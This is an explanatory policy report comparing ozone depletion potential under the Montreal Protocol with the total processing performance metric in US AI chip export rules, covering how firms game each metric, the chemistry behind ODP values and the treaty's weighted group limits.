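# Ozone depletion potential and total processing performance: how two regulatory metrics compare on gaming and on tracking harm

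## Why each rule needed a number

Regulators use ozone depletion potential (ODP) and total processing performance (TPP) as substitutes for harms they cannot measure case by case. ODP is the ozone loss caused by emitting a given mass of a chemical, divided by the loss caused by the same mass of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and foam-making. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, uses ODP to limit how much of those chemicals countries make and use. TPP is a chip's peak arithmetic rate multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The US government uses it, along with a related score called performance density, to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) chips companies may export only with a licence. This report compares how easily a firm can satisfy each metric while defeating its purpose, and how closely each metric tracks the harm it stands for.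 Most of the literature deals with only one of the two metrics, so the comparison has to be inferred from separate sources and should be read as argument.

### What the two regimes control

In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then widely used in refrigerators and air conditioners, might destroy ozone in the stratosphere, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs and related chemicals last long enough in the air to carry chlorine or bromine to the stratosphere, where these elements break down ozone. Researchers believe that the loss has raised skin cancer rates worldwide, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 and limits each country's production and consumption of these chemicals. The treaty, as reprinted by the Attorney General's Chambers in *Revised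 Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore consumes a tonne of CFC when the gas enters its market, even if it then sits in a refrigerator for twenty years. Governments report their figures every year. A United Nations fact sheet, OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), lists eight families of chemicals that the reports cover, including CFCs, halons (used in fire extinguishers) and methyl bromide (a fumigant).

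The US chip rules came later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly since. Exporters need a licence to send a covered chip to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo and to some further groups of countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China at its premises in other countries. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse applications for China, but under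 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case.

### The parts of a chip that matter

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks very quickly. Its circuits sit on one or more dies, small rectangles of silicon cut from a larger wafer. Engineers state its speed in operations per second, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip can usually do more operations per second on values with a shorter bit length, which is the number of binary digits that represent each value. Nvidia's A100, for example, peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a week at that rate (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

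Besides arithmetic speed, a chip's performance depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from its attached memory, and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips. An accelerator with fast arithmetic and slow connections is idle much of the time.

Developers use accelerators for training and inference. In training, they expose a model (a very large set of numbers called parameters) to data and adjust the parameters until the model performs well. In inference, they run the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training a leading model takes a great many chips at once. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size would take 10,000 A100 chips about a year at their peak rate, and longer in practice, because chips rarely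 run at their peak. A buyer's capability depends on how many chips it has as well as how good each one is, but a score for a single chip doesn't account for the number of chips.

### Why regulators do not target the harm itself

A regulator who wanted to penalise ozone loss directly would have to trace a skin cancer in one country to a leaking refrigerator in another. Nobody can do this, because gases from every source mix in the atmosphere. The gases are much easier to count at factories and customs posts, so the treaty sets its limits there.

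Limiting tonnes alone would have left a gap, however, because some of the chemicals destroy far more ozone per tonne than others. *Annex A*, the treaty's first list of controlled substances, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gives halon-1211 an ODP of 3.0 and halon-1301 an ODP of 10.0. The two share a limit. If negotiators had set that limit in tonnes, a producer could have replaced halon-1211 with the same weight of halon-1301, more than tripling the damage to ozone without breaking the law.

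For chips, the harms lie further from the point of sale. BIS names more effective weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and its October 2023 rule also names high-tech surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The same model of accelerator may be used to design missiles and to recommend shoes. BIS wrote in 2023 that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian technology to military development, makes it much harder to tell which sales will stay civilian. Checking after the sale is no easier. Export controls assume that someone can verify how a buyer uses a chip and detect its diversion through third countries, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

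A chip is a physical object with a specification sheet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for chip controls on the grounds that computing power, or "compute", is a core determinant of what AI systems can do, and that governments can locate and track chips because they are physical, much as they do with enriched uranium.

The weak point in this reasoning is the number of steps between the chip and the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes even the compute used to train a particular model as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. A chip's score is one step further from risk because it measures how fast the chip could calculate, not how long anyone ran it or for what purpose.

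Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but defend it on practical grounds. Risk estimates and tests of a model's abilities would follow risk more closely, but they are much harder to carry out, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Chip exporters similarly have to know before shipment whether they need a licence. The 2022 chip rule relied on a count of "operations" without defining the word, and companies complained that they could not work out their own scores. BIS considered writing a manual but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

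### Weights and thresholds

Regulators can use a number of this kind as a weight or a threshold. A weight converts different items into a common unit so that they can be added. A threshold determines which items are controlled, regardless of how many there are.

Suppose a town wants less smoke and gives every model of stove a smoke score. It could set a weighted cap, which lets each landlord install stoves totalling up to 100 points. A landlord could then install twelve stoves that score 8, or swap any one of them for four small stoves that score 2. The town could instead set a threshold, which requires a permit for any stove that scores 8 or more. If the manufacturer trims its stove's score from 8 to 7.4, a landlord can install thirteen of them under the cap instead of twelve, but any number without a permit under the threshold.

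ODP is a weight. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, each country multiplies its annual production of every chemical by that chemical's ODP and adds up the results within each group, then does the same for imports and exports. (For hydrofluorocarbons, which the treaty controls because they warm the climate, countries use global warming potentials as the weights.)

TPP began as a threshold. When a commenter asked in 2023 how the chip rule related to an older control on computers, BIS replied that the chip rule covers the performance of a single chip, while the older one uses a formula for many chips together. Two rules in 2026 added quantity to the chip controls. The January rule allows case-by-case review only if an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau are no more than 50% of its shipments of that product to customers for use in the United States. This limit counts units of a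 single product, so it requires no conversion.

The November rule uses TPP to add up chips of different speeds. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and it counts linked data centres as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It would take 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 to reach that total, or about 570 chips with a TPP of 21,000, so one of the faster chips counts for a little over four of the slower ones. ODP is used in the same way to add up different chemicals, but the treaty's totals are limits, whereas exceeding the rule's total triggers a licence requirement.

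### Two tests for a metric

The first test is resistance to gaming, which means meeting the letter of a metric while defeating its purpose. Firms can do this in two ways, the first of which is to redesign the item so that its score falls. Nvidia's A800 and H800 are the familiar example. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere, apart from slower data links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. Lowering a score is gaming only if the harm does not fall with it. A chemical company that replaces a high-ODP product with a low-ODP one has done what the treaty's negotiators hoped for. Heim and Koessler think training compute resists this kind of gaming fairly well, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker and less risky model.

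The other way is to leave the item alone and move to something outside the rule's scope. The ozone treaty's definition of production leaves out chemicals that manufacturers use up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Its limits on methyl bromide leave out quarantine and pre-shipment uses, as the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* record. Both exemptions are lawful, and both are places to look for gaming. With chips, the obvious gap was rental. A commenter warned BIS before the 2023 rule that Chinese users could send their work to computers abroad, and BIS said that it shared the concern. It closed part of the gap three years later. The press release for the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the prevention of such circumvention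 as the purpose. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.)

A company that smuggles chips or hides a CFC plant is secretly breaking the rule rather than finding a way to satisfy the metric. A better formula may stop companies from redesigning products to avoid the rule, and a broader rule may close an exemption, but neither will catch a smuggler without inspection.

The second test is how well the number tracks harm. Write *m* for an item's score and *h* for the harm it can do. Four properties matter:

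- Correct ranking: if *m*(A) is greater than *m*(B), then *h*(A) is greater than *h*(B).
- Proportionality: an item with twice the score does twice the harm.
- Additivity: the harm from A and B together equals *h*(A) + *h*(B), so that neither item makes the other more or less dangerous.
- Stability over time: the relation between *m* and *h* stays as it was when regulators chose the number.

A threshold needs only stability and correct ranking, mainly among items near the cutoff. A weighted total also needs proportionality and additivity. Without proportionality, firms trade items at the wrong rate. The total can also be wrong when every individual score is right, if the scores don't add up properly. Additivity is a concern for chips because a thousand accelerators can work as one machine only if their interconnects are fast enough.

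Both fields have had trouble keeping their numbers stable. Annex A describes its ODPs as estimates that the parties will review from time to time, and the parties have cut the ODP of methyl bromide, which is listed in another annex, from 0.7 to 0.6. That change corrected an estimate, whereas the relation between compute and capability itself changes. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. But they also see reasons to raise it, since experience may show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies within the rule. They conclude that it is not obvious which way a threshold should move.

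### Different aims

The two regimes have different goals, which limits what a comparison can show. The Montreal Protocol aims to phase out ozone-depleting substances everywhere. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, so nearly every state has reason to want the others to stop. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) notes that the protocol is considered the first UN treaty that every country ratified.

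BIS wants American companies to keep making and selling AI chips, but not to certain buyers. Its January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain US technological superiority, and exporters must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. The November rule waives the new requirement in the five added countries for companies headquartered in the United States, provided exporters report the sales. In BIS's view, then, two chips with identical scores can pose very different risks depending on who holds them. A formula that uses only a chip's specifications can't reflect that difference, so BIS has to address it through the licence.

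A chip exported to China just under the threshold is therefore not necessarily a failure of the rule. BIS said in 2023 that it had kept its controls focused to avoid impairing trade for civil uses, and some exports below the threshold are ones it meant to allow. The ozone treaty has no equivalent, because any tonne of CFC that reaches the air works against its purpose, whoever bought it.

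## Ozone depletion potential: how it is calculated and what it leaves out

Scientists calculate a gas's ozone depletion potential (ODP) by comparing the ozone destroyed by a tonne of that gas with the ozone destroyed by a tonne of CFC-11. For each gas, they add up the loss of ozone between the ground and the top of the atmosphere over the whole time the gas remains in the air. The IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, calls this the "integrated change in total ozone". A tonne of one gas may destroy seventeen times as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11, and a tonne of another only a fiftieth as much.

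Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist then at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed the measure in 1981 and published it in a journal two years later. Computer models of the period gave different estimates of how much ozone a given emission would destroy. Dividing a gas's estimated ozone loss by that of CFC-11 removes part of the difference, because an error in a model's chemistry or winds tends to affect both estimates similarly. Negotiators could therefore agree on how gases compared before anyone knew how much ozone would be lost.

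### From emission to ultraviolet light

Many gases that contain chlorine or bromine break down before they reach the stratosphere. In the lower atmosphere, the hydroxyl radical, a reactive fragment of water, attacks molecules that contain hydrogen. CFCs contain none, so they survive. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as substitutes for CFCs, do contain hydrogen, and most of what escapes breaks down in the lower atmosphere. *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs* (Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2022) lists an overall lifetime of 11.6 years for HCFC-22 and a lifetime of 120 years against loss in the stratosphere alone. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the gas that breaks down in the stratosphere, which is about 10% for HCFC-22 and about 95% for CFC-11.

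In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off the molecule. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O<sub>3</sub>), and a free oxygen atom (O) sets the chlorine loose again:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, which makes it a catalyst. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. Bromine works in a similar way but destroys more ozone per atom, because its storage compounds break down easily, leaving more of it active. Fluorine destroys almost no ozone because it binds tightly to hydrogen and stays bound. Hydrofluorocarbons, which contain fluorine but neither chlorine nor bromine, therefore have an ODP of zero.

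ODP covers ozone loss but not the extra ultraviolet light that reaches the ground or the illness that light causes. It also averages over the globe, so a given loss counts the same over Antarctica as over Australia, although far more people live in Australia.

### The formula

Scientists can calculate an ODP by simulating the atmosphere with and without the gas. Solomon, Mills and colleagues (1992), in *On the evaluation of ozone depletion potentials*, developed a shortcut that relies more on measurements. They used observations of methane, CFC-11 and ozone loss to work out where in the stratosphere gases release their chlorine and how that relates to the ozone missing there. Their method rests on two assumptions: that chlorine caused all the ozone destruction observed at the time, and that the loss in each place is proportional to the chlorine released there. The result is a "semi-empirical"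 formula, which assessments still use alongside the models:

ODP = Φ × (*τ* / *τ*<sub>CFC-11</sub>) × (*M*<sub>CFC-11</sub> / *M*) × (*n*<sub>Cl</sub> + *α* *n*<sub>Br</sub>) / 3

- Φ is the fractional release factor relative to CFC-11. Researchers sample stratospheric air, compare how much of the gas remains with how much entered, and infer the fraction that has broken up and released its halogens (here, chlorine and bromine). They then divide by the fraction for CFC-11.
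- *τ* is the atmospheric lifetime, the time in which a quantity of the gas falls to about 37% of its starting amount. A gas that lasts twice as long builds up to twice the concentration for the same rate of emission.
- *M* is the molar mass, the weight of a fixed number of molecules. A tonne of a heavy gas contains fewer molecules than a tonne of a light one, so a higher *M* lowers the ODP.
- *n*<sub>Cl</sub> and *n*<sub>Br</sub> are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in each molecule. The formula divides by 3 because CFC-11 has three chlorine atoms.
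- *α* is the number of chlorine atoms that would destroy as much ozone as one bromine atom. Burkholder and colleagues use 60.

For CFC-11 itself every ratio equals 1, and so does the result.

Halon-1301, a gas for extinguishing fires in places such as aircraft and computer rooms, shows how the factors combine. Its molecule has one carbon atom, three fluorine atoms and one bromine atom. The bromine gives a halogen term of 60 / 3 = 20. The gas lasts 72 years against 52 for CFC-11, a ratio of 1.38. Its molar mass is 148.9 grams against 137.4, which gives 0.92. Multiplying the three produces 25.5, so the formula reduces to

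ODP of halon-1301 = 25.5 × Φ

Halon-1301 breaks up more slowly than CFC-11 in the stratosphere, so its Φ is below 1. Burkholder and colleagues list an ODP of 17 for the gas, which corresponds to a Φ of about 0.67. Because this Φ is calculated from their ODP, it illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. A Φ of 0.60 would give an ODP of 15.3, close to the 15.2 that OzonAction quotes from the 2014 scientific assessment. A modest change in Φ, which is hard to measure, can therefore change the ODP by a tenth.

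The treaty's figure for halon-1301 is 10, so by the 2022 estimate each tonne does 1.7 times the damage that the treaty counts. Changing *α* from 60 to 45, the value the IPCC used in its account of the formula, lowers the result from 17 to about 12.8. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula would give the treaty's 10 only if one bromine atom destroyed as much ozone as about 35 chlorine atoms.

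Halon-1211 has a chlorine atom as well as a bromine atom, so its halogen term, 61 / 3, is slightly higher than halon-1301's. Its ODP is only 7.1, mainly because it lasts 16 years in the atmosphere, compared with 72 for halon-1301. The fumigant methyl bromide lasts less than ten months, but its bromine still gives it an ODP of 0.57.

### How the time horizon changes the ranking

The ODP formula compares the ozone loss from two gases at steady state. If a factory emits a gas at a constant rate, the amount in the air rises until losses match emissions. The amount then equals the yearly emission multiplied by the gas's lifetime in years. A single release of each gas gives the same ratio if scientists count all the ozone loss it ever causes, because that total is also proportional to the lifetime.

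CFC-115, a refrigerant with a lifetime of 540 years, takes many centuries to do all its damage to ozone, while HCFC-22 does most of its damage within two decades. A time-dependent ODP counts only the ozone loss that the gas and CFC-11 each cause within a chosen number of years. Susan Solomon and Daniel Albritton calculated such values in 1992.

A rough version needs only the lifetimes. If a gas decays exponentially and each remaining kilogram destroys ozone at a constant rate, the share of the damage done within *T* years is 1 − e<sup>−*T*/*τ*</sup>. The figures below are the steady-state ODP multiplied by this share and divided by the corresponding share for CFC-11. They use the 2022 ODPs and lifetimes in Burkholder and colleagues and ignore the few years a gas takes to reach the stratosphere, so they are illustrations, not published estimates.

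| Chemical | Lifetime (years) | ODP over 20 years | ODP over 100 years | Steady-state ODP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halon-1301 | 72 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| CFC-115 | 540 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| HCFC-22 | 11.6 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

A tonne of CFC-115 does about twelve times as much damage as a tonne of HCFC-22 in the steady state, but about half as much over 20 years. Methyl bromide does less damage per tonne than CFC-11 in the long run but more over 20 years.

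Which column a regulator should use depends on the aim. The steady-state value suits a treaty meant to protect the ozone layer permanently, and it doesn't require the parties to agree on a time horizon. But it understates how much ozone a short-lived gas destroys soon after its release. This mattered in the 1990s, when companies were replacing CFCs with HCFCs and stratospheric chlorine was approaching its peak. A government worried mainly about those years had reason to weight HCFCs more heavily than the treaty did.

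### Gases that vanish within months

ODP works best for gases that last long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. A molecule of CFC-11 from Norway and one from Brazil have almost the same chance of reaching the stratosphere, so the same ODP applies to both. Gases with lifetimes of less than about half a year do not have time to mix. They are more likely to reach the stratosphere if emitted where strong updraughts carry air up quickly, as over parts of the tropics.

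Burkholder and colleagues warn that their figures for short-lived gases are representative values that probably do not hold for every place and time of emission. They put the ODP of bromoform, which lasts about two weeks, between 1 and 5. They give no ODP for dichloromethane, a common industrial solvent. Its typical lifetime is 176 days, but local lifetimes range from 95 to 1,070 days.

*Scenarios and Information for Policymakers* (Daniel, Reimann and colleagues, 2022) estimates that if dichloromethane emissions stay at their present level, they will reduce ozone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 Dobson units between 2020 and 2070. (Dobson units measure the amount of ozone overhead, which averages about 300 units.) Ending all emissions of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls would add about 2 units over the same period. The treaty does not cover dichloromethane or the other short-lived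 chlorinated solvents. To add dichloromethane to a weighted limit, the parties would have to choose between a single average ODP, which would be wrong for most individual sources, and separate values by region and season, which customs officers would struggle to apply.

An industry paper, *The Ozone Depletion Potential Definition and Very Short-Lived Substances*, describes another problem with the metric. Chemicals that last less than a few months act mostly in the lower atmosphere, where ozone is a pollutant whose level has risen substantially over the past century. A measure of total ozone combines this layer with the protective one above, so it can count the removal of polluting ozone near the ground as damage to the protective layer. Fluorocarbon makers sell some of these chemicals and would benefit from lower scores for them, but the definition does have this flaw. The flaw matters little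 for CFCs, which do nearly all their damage in the stratosphere.

### Nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soils, contains neither chlorine nor bromine, so the semi-empirical formula would give it an ODP of zero. But it does deplete ozone, because part of it turns into nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, and these destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle. Scientists have to calculate its ODP with atmospheric models instead, and Burkholder and colleagues list it as 0.017.

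Measured by ODP, a tonne of nitrous oxide is about one-sixtieth as harmful to ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. But the air contains nearly 1,500 times as many molecules of nitrous oxide, some of them from natural sources, and human activity keeps adding more. In a 2009 paper in *Science*, A. R. Ravishankara, John Daniel and Robert Portmann multiplied emissions by ODP and found that nitrous oxide had become the most important ozone-depleting emission from human activity. They expected it to remain so through the century. Daniel and colleagues compare a middling path for future emissions with one that includes strong cuts in nitrous oxide. They find that the cuts would add an average of 0.5 Dobson units of ozone between 2020 and 2070, about a quarter of the gain from ending all emissions of the controlled chemicals.

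The Montreal Protocol does not limit nitrous oxide, and governments deal with it mainly as a greenhouse gas. The omission comes from the protocol's list of controlled chemicals, not from ODP. Researchers used ODP to show how large the nitrous oxide problem was, but the metric has no effect under the protocol on a chemical that the parties have not listed.

### Stored chemicals and the date of recovery

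Scientists define ODP per tonne emitted, but the treaty applies it to tonnes produced and consumed. Much can happen to a gas between production and emission. CFCs remain in old insulating foam and refrigerators, and halons remain in fire-extinguishing systems. Specialists call these stocks banks. A gas has the same ODP whether it escapes on the day it leaves the factory or thirty years later, so if owners eventually release everything they hold, the treaty total is correct but includes the gas before it is emitted. The total is too high if owners destroy some of the gas, unless the country claims a credit for the destruction.

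Most future emissions will come from banks. To measure their effect, Daniel and colleagues use an index called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, which adds up the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighting bromine more heavily because it destroys ozone more efficiently. The recovery date is when this index is expected to return to its 1980 level. Stopping all future emissions of the controlled chemicals would bring that date forward by 16 years at middle latitudes and 19 years over the poles. Adding a hypothetical million tonnes of CFC-11 to the bank would delay it by almost four years at middle latitudes. The size of the banks is uncertain. Between the 2018 and 2022 assessments, scientists pushed the expected date back by four years at middle latitudes and seven over the poles, mainly because they had raised their estimate of the CFC-11 bank.

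A recovery date is easy to understand but awkward to use as a measure of harm. Daniel and colleagues note that the index will be falling so slowly by mid-century that a small change in concentration moves the date a long way. They add that nobody could detect a shift of a few years in the real atmosphere, because natural variation in ozone would hide it. The date can also fail to reflect harm. A short-lived gas emitted in 2030 will destroy ozone but be gone long before the index returns to its 1980 level, so it won't delay the recovery date.

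John Pyle and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Integrated ozone depletion as a metric for ozone recovery* (2022). Their measure adds up the ozone loss that an emission causes over time, in units such as Dobson units multiplied by years. A loss of 1 Dobson unit for ten years and a loss of 2 for five years both come to 10. The result depends on the amount of gas emitted, the gas's overall lifetime and its lifetime in the stratosphere, which together determine how much of the gas breaks down where it can harm the ozone layer.

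Dividing the integrated ozone depletion from a tonne of some gas by that from a tonne of CFC-11 gives, in effect, the gas's ODP. Because ODP is a ratio, it can show that one gas is worse than another but not how much ozone the world will lose. Integrated depletion is an absolute amount, which makes it more useful for judging a particular leak, bank or illegal factory. Pyle and colleagues offered it as a complement to ODP and did not suggest rewriting the treaty's limits.

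### The treaty's values and the scientific ones

A panel of scientists reviews ODPs about every four years for the parties to the treaty. The latest review is almost complete, and NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report, after an executive summary earlier in the year. The comparison below therefore uses the full table from the 2022 assessment.

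| Chemical | Treaty ODP | Scientific ODP (2022) | Scientific value ÷ treaty value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| CFC-114 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Halon-1211 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Halon-1301 | 10.0 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Halon-2402 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.69 |

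The treaty's values are too high for most of the chlorine compounds in the table and much too low for all three halons. The halon errors are more serious because they understate the harm. But the treaty puts halons in a separate group from CFCs, so nobody can use the low figures to exchange CFCs for halons.

For less common chemicals, the treaty includes a deliberate margin for error. UNEP's *Annex C* gives a range of values for many HCFCs that have several isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms arranged differently, and countries must use the highest value. For one formula in the HCFC-235 family, the range runs from 0.03 to 0.52, so a country must count the least damaging isomer at about seventeen times its estimated effect. Even the highest value can be too low. The annex gives 0.02 to 0.06 for the HCFC-123 family, but Burkholder and colleagues put one isomer, HCFC-123b, at 0.124.

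The parties have rarely changed these figures, despite promising to review them periodically. The clearest exception is methyl bromide, whose ODP they cut from 0.7 to 0.6 at their seventh meeting, in 1995, when they also scheduled an end to most of its uses.

That revision had almost no effect on how much methyl bromide anyone could make or use. Methyl bromide is the only gas in its group, and the parties had set its limits as percentages of each country's 1991 level, so the ODP cancels out. Suppose a country consumed 1,000 tonnes in 1991 and later had to cut to 75%. With an ODP of 0.7, its 1991 level was 700 ODP-weighted tonnes and its limit 525, which allows 750 tonnes of the gas. With an ODP of 0.6, the level was 600 and the limit 450, which also allows 750 tonnes.

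A change to one chemical's figure does not cancel out in a group of several chemicals. Raising the figure for halon-1301 alone, for example, would tighten the limit for countries that had shifted towards that chemical since the baseline year and loosen it for those that had shifted away. The parties would have to renegotiate a deal they had already made. OzonAction's simpler reason for fixing the figures is that everyone can then report on the same basis.

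The scientific estimates have also moved back and forth. According to OzonAction, the estimate for methyl bromide was 0.37 in the 1998 assessment (which misprinted it as 0.57), 0.38 in 2002, 0.51 in 2006 and 0.66 in 2010. By 2022 it was 0.57. If the parties had followed each assessment, they would have cut their figure by more than a third and then raised it back to roughly where it started. The estimates vary partly because soil and seawater absorb methyl bromide, so its lifetime depends on processes that are harder to measure than the breakdown of a CFC.

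Exact ODP values matter less as a limit approaches zero, because a ban on production allows no tonnes of a chemical, whatever its ODP. Errors in the values had their greatest effect in the early years, when countries still had large allowances to divide among the chemicals in each group.

### ODP on the four properties

ODP ranks the main families of chemicals correctly, with halons doing more damage per tonne than CFCs, and CFCs doing far more than HCFCs. The treaty's ranking is less reliable within a family. It places CFC-12 and CFC-114 above CFC-113, while the 2022 estimates place them below it. The ranking also depends on counting damage over the very long run, since the order of CFC-115 and HCFC-22 reverses over shorter periods.

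Ozone depletion potential tracks damage well for different amounts of one chemical, since two tonnes of CFC-11 do very nearly twice the damage of one. Across chemicals, its accuracy depends on the weights. Under the treaty's weights, a producer that gave up 100 tonnes of CFC-114 could make 125 tonnes of CFC-113 with no change in the official total. By the 2022 estimates, the damage would almost double, from the equivalent of 53 tonnes of CFC-11 to about 103. In practice, the chemicals' different uses limited such exchanges, since CFC-113 was mainly a solvent and CFC-114 was used in refrigeration and aerosols.

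Additivity is a good approximation for small changes but a poor one where ozone loss is already severe. *Bromine-chlorine coupling in the Antarctic Ozone Hole* modelled a parcel of polar air with different amounts of chlorine and bromine, and predicted that more than 90% of the ozone would be destroyed in every case. With less bromine, chlorine destroyed more ozone and made up much of the difference. One bromine atom had 33 to 55 times the effect of one chlorine atom, depending on the mixture, whereas the ODP formula uses a single value everywhere. Nitrous oxide also interacts with chlorine, since the nitrogen oxides it produces can tie chlorine up in a less reactive form. Daniel and colleagues likewise caution that the combined effect of several changes in emissions is not always the sum of their separate effects.

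These interactions also make a gas's ozone depletion potential (ODP) less stable, because the damage a tonne of it does depends on what else is in the stratosphere, which changes over decades. So far, ODPs have changed little compared with the differences between chemicals. OzonAction and Burkholder and colleagues give estimates for halon-1301 from assessments between 1998 and 2022, and all lie between 12 and 17. Halon-1301's ODP is more than 400 times that of HCFC-22.

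## How the Montreal Protocol limits weighted totals within groups

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's ODP tonnes (tonnes multiplied by ODP) within each group of chemicals. The treaty calls a group's total a "calculated level". A country may make more of one chemical if it makes less of another in the same group, but it may not offset an increase in one group with a cut in another.

### The calculation in Article 3

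For example, a country might trade in both CFC-12, a refrigerant with a treaty ODP of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent with an ODP of 0.8.

| | Production | Imports | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 (tonnes) | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| CFC-113 (tonnes) | 500 | 50 | 150 |
| Group total (ODP tonnes) | 1,400 | 140 | 420 |

A country that produces 1,400 ODP tonnes, imports 140 and exports 420 has a consumption of 1,120 ODP tonnes. Production and consumption have separate limits. Under Article 3, as published by UNEP, countries since 1993 have not been able to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If a tenth of this country's exports went to such a buyer, its official consumption would rise to 1,162 ODP tonnes, even though no more gas had reached its own market.

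Suppose the country is already at both limits. If its factories make 50 fewer tonnes of CFC-113, the total falls by 50 × 0.8 = 40 ODP tonnes, and they can make 40 more tonnes of CFC-12. They can't make 4 more tonnes of halon-1301 instead, even though that also comes to 40 ODP tonnes, because halons belong to a different group.

The double limit, on production and consumption, was a compromise. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this part of the treaty for the United States, describes its origin in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. The European Community wanted to limit only production. It exported about 40% of what it made, so as the limit tightened it could have supplied its own market by exporting less, leaving its foreign customers short. The United States wanted to limit consumption. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission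 agreed on limiting both. Neither had authority to propose this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it.

### Why the negotiators chose groups

In April 1987, five months before the signing, negotiators in Geneva still disagreed about which chemicals to cover. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the United States wanted a freeze on all the long-lived chemicals, including halons, "weighted collectively" by their capacity to deplete ozone. The European Community's offer covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

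The scientists advising the meeting thought the European list was too short. CFC-11 and CFC-12 accounted for about 70% of predicted ozone loss, but a treaty that limited only those two would have let manufacturers switch to CFC-114 or CFC-115, which also have long lifetimes and large ODPs. The scientists recommended regulating the long-lived chemicals as a group.

CFC-113 was more contentious. It accounted for about 12% of predicted ozone loss, and production was growing fast. Electronics companies washed semiconductor chips with it because water left traces that made the chips malfunction. Japan, which had a large electronics industry, resisted controls on it. A shared limit made CFC-113 easier to include, because a country could keep using it by cutting CFC-11 and CFC-12 faster. By the end of the session, delegations broadly agreed to freeze all three and count them together. Mostafa Tolba,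 the head of UNEP, called the decision to combine them a major advance.

The scientists estimated world halon production at about 20 million kilograms a year, compared with 160 million for CFC-113. Multiplying these figures by the scientists' ODPs gives halons and CFC-113 roughly equal shares of the predicted ozone loss. But the scientists regarded the halon ODPs as provisional and warned that they would rise with the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere. One delegate objected that the group had no mandate to discuss halons. Reinstein recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in keeping halons for military use, particularly in aircraft.

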